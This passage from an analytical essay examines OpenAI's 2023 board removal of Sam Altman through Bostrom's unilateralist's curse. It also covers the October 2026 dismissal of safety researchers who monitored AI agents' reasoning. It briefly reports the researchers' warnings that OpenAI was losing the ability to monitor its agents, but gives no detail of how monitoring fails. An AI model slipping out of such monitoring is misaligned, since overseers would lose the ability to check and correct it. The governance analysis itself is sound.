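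The removal also brought Altman more scrutiny. The Mendocino Voice reported that at the trial, Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them. All four had taken part in the events of November 2023, and without the removal their complaints would probably have stayed inside OpenAI.

It is less clear that safety-minded people benefited from this. Altman kept his job, and the testimony came out in a lawsuit brought by Musk, a competitor. Axios reported that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the company and profit from it. Jurors who distrusted Musk had a reason to discount the safety argument too.

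### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They worked on monitoring its models, including checking what AI agents are "thinking" as they work. The two sides give very different accounts of why the researchers were dismissed.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote on X that OpenAI said it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company told him this only verbally and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor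 its agents.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They feared that the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to drop its promise to give outside auditors a permanent place in the company.

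OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in their letter. The company denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed the statement at length. In it, OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should make sure advanced models can still be monitored.

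OpenAI and the researchers both connect the dismissals to what the researchers shared with people outside the company. They disagree about whether sharing it broke the rules, and whether OpenAI would have been more lenient with employees who did the same thing but had raised fewer concerns. OpenAI has not published what it found, and the researchers say it never told them exactly what they had done wrong, so an outsider can't judge who is right. If OpenAI signs the contracts with outside assessors and gives them real access, the researchers' fear about the auditors will look less justified, but that won't explain why they were fired.

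Wang wrote that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The dispute arose from the Hugging Face investigation and the company's rules on sharing information. Neither side's explanation depends on the board's removal of Altman in 2023, so the remark is not good evidence of a link to the departures of Sutskever, Toner and McCauley.

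## Competing readings of what the episode teaches

No prominent commentator seems to have analysed Altman's removal as a case of the unilateralist's curse, so any test of whether it fits has to start from the model's conditions. Commentators and participants have offered at least five other explanations of what went wrong, and some of them are relevant to whether those conditions held.

### The curse inside the board

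The unilateralist's curse arises in groups where any one member can act alone, but no OpenAI director could remove Altman alone. Removing him took four signatures, which gave each of the four signers a veto. The model predicts that such a group will act too rarely. Four independent judges, each with a veto, would approve a harmful removal about once in 1,600 times if the harm is the size of a typical error in their judgment.

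But the four did not judge independently. According to Global News, Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever's approach to her, and Sutskever got most of his material from Murati. The directors also had some evidence that did not come from Murati. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes The New Yorker's account of how McCauley learned of the GPT-4 test in India. As she left a meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach", which Altman had not mentioned in many hours of briefing the board.

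The four directors' judgments were therefore only partly independent. If half the variance in each director's error came from a common source, all four would approve a harmful removal about 2 percent of the time. That is more than 30 times the risk if their errors were independent, but well below the 16 percent risk if all four relied on a single shared signal.

The directors had to estimate both whether Altman was misleading them and how the company would react to his removal. They had several sources on his honesty, so their agreement about it was much stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Their agreement that OpenAI would cope without him was only slightly stronger evidence than a single opinion, because they had almost no sources on how the company would react.

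### The board as one actor among many

From outside, the board looks much more like a unilateralist. It acted alone, and hundreds of employees, the other executives and the investors would have objected if asked.

The model, though, depends on how many people could have taken the action, and only the board could dismiss Altman. Each of the scientists who kept quiet about the HIV strain could have disclosed it, but Microsoft and the employees had no power to remove him. With only one possible actor, there is no reason to expect that the most optimistic of many estimates decided the matter. The board may have been badly wrong, but the curse isn't needed to explain a mistake by a single decision-maker.

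The people involved also probably did not all have the same aim. In his timeline of the weekend, Zvi saw no villains, only people with "wildly different information and different models of the world", which is close to the model's assumptions about its agents. Yet Microsoft had billions invested and employees were about to sell shares. D'Angelo had told Forbes in January 2023 that there was "no outcome" in which OpenAI became one of the big five technology companies, but some of the people who owned part of it presumably hoped it would.

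To the extent that the directors and investors disagreed because their interests differed, the directors had no reason to defer to the investors' judgment. The directors' duty was to humanity, and an investor who objects to losing money hasn't shown that humanity would be worse off.

### Whether waiting for a majority brings the curse back

Sutskever considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited for a board that might agree. This could matter because, in the model, repeated attempts can raise the risk of a harmful removal as much as extra people do. If four directors rely on one shared signal that changes between attempts, and a single success is final, the chance of a harmful removal after four attempts is 49.9 percent, the same as with four people who can each act alone.

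The board's membership changed, while Sutskever's own opinion seems to have been steady. There is no sign that he proposed removing Altman and lost.

The danger is in timing a proposal according to who has left the board, not in the board's smaller size. If all the directors vote on honest, independent estimates, a harmful proposal gets five votes out of nine about 0.7 percent of the time, and four out of six equally often. But a majority that exists only because the likely opponents have gone is weaker evidence for a proposal than the same majority when nobody timed the vote around departures.

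How much weaker depends on why those opponents would have voted no. Sutskever was waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, and a board may well judge better without votes cast out of friendship. But Reid Hoffman, who left in March, had co-founded LinkedIn and knew how start-up employees and investors behave. Platformer wrote that by November the board had "arguably skewed away" from corporate interests. Someone like Hoffman might have opposed the removal for the good reason that he could foresee what the staff would do.

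Waiting restores a weak form of the unilateralist's curse, because people can hold a proposal back until the group deciding on it is one that approves. The directors' shared blind spot about the staff probably did more harm.

### A sound decision, badly carried out

Many people who think Altman deserved to go also think the directors handled his removal badly. Skeet (2023), writing in Fortune ten days after the firing, argued that directors who feel a chief executive is not fulfilling the mission "have cause to act". She cited, as a possible sign of such a failure, a podcast from days before the firing in which Altman called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless term". The remark is striking because OpenAI's mission is about AGI, but it does not appear among the reasons the directors have since given under oath.

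At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had skipped the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo and had wrongly assured colleagues that the model didn't need one. Schizer said no board could tolerate this, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati's testimony contradicts the first assumption but supports the second.

The New Yorker's account of a call after the firing bears on whether a warning would have been enough. The directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and people on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Zvi notes that Altman doesn't recall saying this. If he did, the directors could reasonably have concluded that new rules would not have helped. But he had just lost his job, and he would probably have responded differently to a warning a month earlier.

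This reading separates the decision from its execution more cleanly than the directors could. They were voting on whether to remove Altman that week, with Murati as his successor and a statement that gave no examples, rather than on whether he deserved to be chief executive. Planning is part of deciding, and Zvi called the attempt "insufficiently considered and planned and massively botched". Later evidence tends to support the directors' opinion of Altman, but it doesn't justify the choice they made.

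### Legal power without real power

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a different lesson, that the board had the power "on paper" but much of it seemed to lie with "Altman personally, and the employees and Microsoft", as DailyAI quoted him. An opinion article in Scientific American described the nonprofit as "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". An interviewee told Fortune during the crisis that investors usually have a lot of influence, and that OpenAI's investors had it "because they provide the capital" rather than through any formal right.

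Altman has said much the same. On a podcast, he said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this its own kind of governance failure. When the remark came up at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had him clarify that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Savitt had reason to stress the board's formal authority, because OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned nonprofit control.

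Savitt's point is correct but incomplete. Nobody overruled the directors, and they used their position to win an investigation and to keep Altman off the new board. But they could make Altman leave only by accepting that most of the company might leave with him. One commenter on Zvi's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* argued that if the swing director isn't willing to destroy the organisation, the person who can destroy it is in control. Sutskever was the swing director, and he gave way within three days.

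Even the directors' legal power may have been limited. According to the New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei found a provision in the first Microsoft deal that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that it existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. If the provision was still in force in 2023, the directors could not have completed the merger with Anthropic without Microsoft's consent.

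In the model's terms, this makes OpenAI look less like a group in which any member could act alone and more like one in which several parties could block action. A lasting removal needed the cooperation of the senior executives, most of the staff and Microsoft, and any of them could block it. Such groups block good actions as well as bad ones, so a chief executive who really was dangerous might have survived in the same way.

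It is uncertain how much of the board's weakness predated the firing. Nobody knows whether as many staff would have rallied to Altman if Murati had told her colleagues on Friday that the complaints were hers and that she stood by them. The five days are therefore better evidence that this board lacked power over OpenAI than that any nonprofit board would lack power over a company it governs.

### A race against Altman

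On the day Altman's return became public, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation for the board's haste, which Willison (2023) preserved on his blog. If Altman expelled Toner, he would have a temporary majority, which he could use to appoint one director, then others, until he had a "full, perpetual board majority". On this view, the directors would have lost their power to act if they had let Altman move first.

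If Toner had left and Sutskever had stayed loyal, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held a majority, with three of the five remaining seats. There is also good evidence that Altman was trying to remove her. He told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for her paper, which he considered dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", he wrote, according to a New York Times report that Zvi quotes. Later testimony strengthened Gwern's case. Sutskever admitted that he had once supported Toner's removal, and McCauley swore that Altman had misreported her own opinion on it.

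Still, the threat depended on Sutskever, and once he joined the other three, they had a majority. Commenters on Zvi's post asked why they didn't use it for something less drastic, such as filling the vacant seats. Two new independent directors would have made a board of eight and given the group six votes, one more than it needed, so it would have kept its majority even if Sutskever changed his mind. Another commenter suggested calling all six directors together, announcing what the four intended, and inviting Altman and Brockman to argue against it before the vote.

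Both ideas would have taken time. Under the 2016 bylaws a meeting needed at least 48 hours' notice, which would have given Altman plenty of time to try to persuade one of the four. The directors had also been unable to agree on new members since spring, and any recruit would have wanted to know what was going on. A third commenter thought the 4–2 split was really four groups of two, one, one and two, and that the majority was a coalition that held together only briefly. Sutskever's reversal suggests that this was right.

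Gwern's explanation therefore explains the speed of the vote well. It explains less well the wish to remove Altman, which Sutskever had held long before the dispute over Toner's paper. It does not explain the board's silence afterwards, because the four directors could have written a page of reasons even in a hurry.

### Inexperienced directors

Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience "in board matters". Nadella called it "amateur city", Observer reported. A critic told Fortune (2023) on the Monday that people in Silicon Valley tend not to focus on governance, although "bad governance can destroy a company".

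Some details in Sutskever's deposition fit this reading. He rarely dealt with Toner and McCauley in 2023. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. They seemed to him to have "some familiarity" with the company's operations, though he found it hard to judge. Directors with so little contact with the company would have had little sense of how employees regarded Altman. The search for a successor also looked improvised. According to Zvi, Shear was the third choice, after Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI.

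Neither Sutskever nor Nadella is a neutral judge of the board. Sutskever was one of the four directors who removed Altman. He had worked at OpenAI since its founding and had ample chance to know the staff, yet he misjudged them as badly as anyone. Nadella learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

The board's inexperience explains particular omissions, such as the missing witnesses and the missing explanation, but it explains only part of the episode. An experienced board would probably have foreseen that OpenAI's staff and Microsoft would fight the removal, and might therefore have left Altman in place. That would have avoided the crisis, but the directors would still not have known whether they could believe him.

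### A fight over control

Once the outlines of the deal were known, Zvi wrote that the crisis "was and still is a fight about control of OpenAI". Most coverage noticed that the directors seemed willing to let OpenAI collapse but missed his point that Altman was equally willing if he couldn't run it. Zvi therefore took Toner's remark about the mission to mean that an OpenAI entirely under Altman's control might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI, a narrower claim than the one her critics heard.

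He also thought the directors had "only one move", to fire the chief executive or not. This would explain why months of smaller complaints ended in such a drastic step. But he overstated the point, since a majority could also have added directors or imposed reporting rules. Zvi's defenders replied that neither would have stopped Altman from trying to take over the board.

The evidence for a struggle over control is strong. The directors had fought about board seats since April, and both Shear and WilmerHale denied that the removal was about product safety. The New Yorker also reports that, in his early days as chief executive, Altman privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if the two of them ever thought it necessary. All three confirmed that the pact existed, though Altman disputed the magazine's description of it and Brockman called it informal. According to the passage Zvi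 quotes, the board was alarmed to learn of what amounted to a "shadow board".

Control and safety are hard to separate here, however, because whoever controls an AI company decides how much it devotes to making its models safe. OpenAI had promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 percent. A director who cares about safety would therefore want control. The narrower claim, that the directors did not fire Altman over a particular model or to slow AI down, fits all the testimony.

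If the removal was mainly a struggle over who should run OpenAI, the unilateralist's curse is the wrong explanation, because more humility about one's estimates doesn't settle a contest between people who each want the deciding vote. Sutskever now seems to expect such contests. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians. He thought a saint would find it very hard to get there.

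How much any of this matters depends partly on what readers already believe about AI, as a commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* pointed out to other effective altruists. People who expect dangerous AI soon will think the disaster was losing control of OpenAI, while others will think it was letting a dispute about AI damage the effective altruism movement as a whole.

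### A better procedure

The directors could have prepared much better without giving up their plan. Sutskever's memo named witnesses, but he hadn't spoken to them. When Eddy asked why at his deposition, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me." So fear of a leak was not his reason, though it may have been the other three directors' reason.

Suppose the four had taken these steps before signing anything.

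| Step | Failure it addresses | Added risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Interview Kwon, Lightcap, McGrew, Ryder, Welinder and Yoon | Second-hand evidence, mostly from Murati | High, because several of them worked closely with Altman |
| Have outside counsel test the memo and the plan | Poor legal advice, and nobody to argue the other side | Low, because lawyers have a duty of confidentiality |
| Write a statement of reasons with examples the directors knew first-hand | The silence after the vote | Almost none, because the directors and their lawyers could draft it |
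| Get Murati's written commitment to lead and to defend the decision | A successor who worked to reverse it | Moderate, because she already knew of the complaints but might refuse |

The real risk of a unilateralist's curse was in the interviews. Any one of the six witnesses could have warned Altman, quite possibly because they sincerely believed it was best for OpenAI, and one warning would have been enough. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of warning him, the chance that at least one would do so was about 26 percent. At 10 percent each, it was about 47 percent.

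A director could have reduced this risk by asking a narrower question. The board was entitled to know how safety reviews worked, so Toner or McCauley could have asked Kwon, without mentioning Altman's job, whether the legal team had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip one. Kwon's answer would have tested the most specific charge in the memo. The other interviews could have waited until Altman was on leave.

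Outside counsel would have been a modest improvement, since the directors already had lawyers. But counsel experienced in investigating executives could have separated what the directors knew from what Murati had told Sutskever, and advised the directors which facts they could safely publish.

Khaleej Times reported that Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she might well have refused to sign. The directors would then have had an opponent who knew the plan. But they took nearly the same risk by telling her on Thursday night, when her answer could no longer change anything. If she had refused a few weeks earlier, they could have looked for another successor, though each candidate they approached could also have revealed the plan.

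The interviews were the most dangerous step, and they would mainly have improved the directors' judgment of Altman's honesty, which was already better than their judgment of how the staff would react. The statement and the commitment were safer and bore directly on the staff's reaction, so a board that could manage only two of the four steps should have chosen those.

The better procedure would not have guaranteed that the removal lasted. The New Yorker reported that Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and that his phone records show he spent more than 12 hours a day on calls. Employees would still have worried about their share sale. But the procedure would have given the directors several chances to discover that the plan was failing while they could still drop it.

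### What the principle of conformity would have required

Bostrom and his co-authors offer three ways of following their principle, and they point in different directions here.

Sharing evidence would have led the directors to talk to people who knew things they didn't. Three more directors reading the same memo added votes but little information. One conversation with Kwon would have added more, as would one with someone who knew how engineers felt about Altman.

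Imagining a vote would have helped the directors only if they had imagined it accurately. Sutskever expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, so he would have pictured many of them abstaining.

Deferring to the institution with authority over the decision gives the most awkward result, because that institution was the board. On this version of the principle, the employees and Microsoft should have deferred to the directors, and they refused. That conclusion favors the directors a little too much. People defer to a board partly because they expect it to hear both sides, and these four directors kept their decision from the board's other two members until they had made it.

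The staff letter gave the directors little evidence about whether Altman had misled them, even though 747 people were on one side and, by Monday night, three were on the other. The principle gives weight to other people's honest and separate estimates of the same thing, and most signatories had not seen the evidence about Altman.

The employees' letter was strong evidence about whether OpenAI could function without Altman, which the board had misjudged. The employees were the best source on this question because they were describing what they themselves would do. Anyone who had overestimated the company's chances should have revised that estimate on Monday. Sutskever did, and he could do so without changing his mind about Altman.

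But the letter was also a threat. A colleague's warning that a plan will fail is evidence about the plan, but if he adds that he will make it fail, he has lowered its value himself. A director who always yields to such threats gives a veto to whoever can do the most damage, which in November 2023 was arguably Microsoft.
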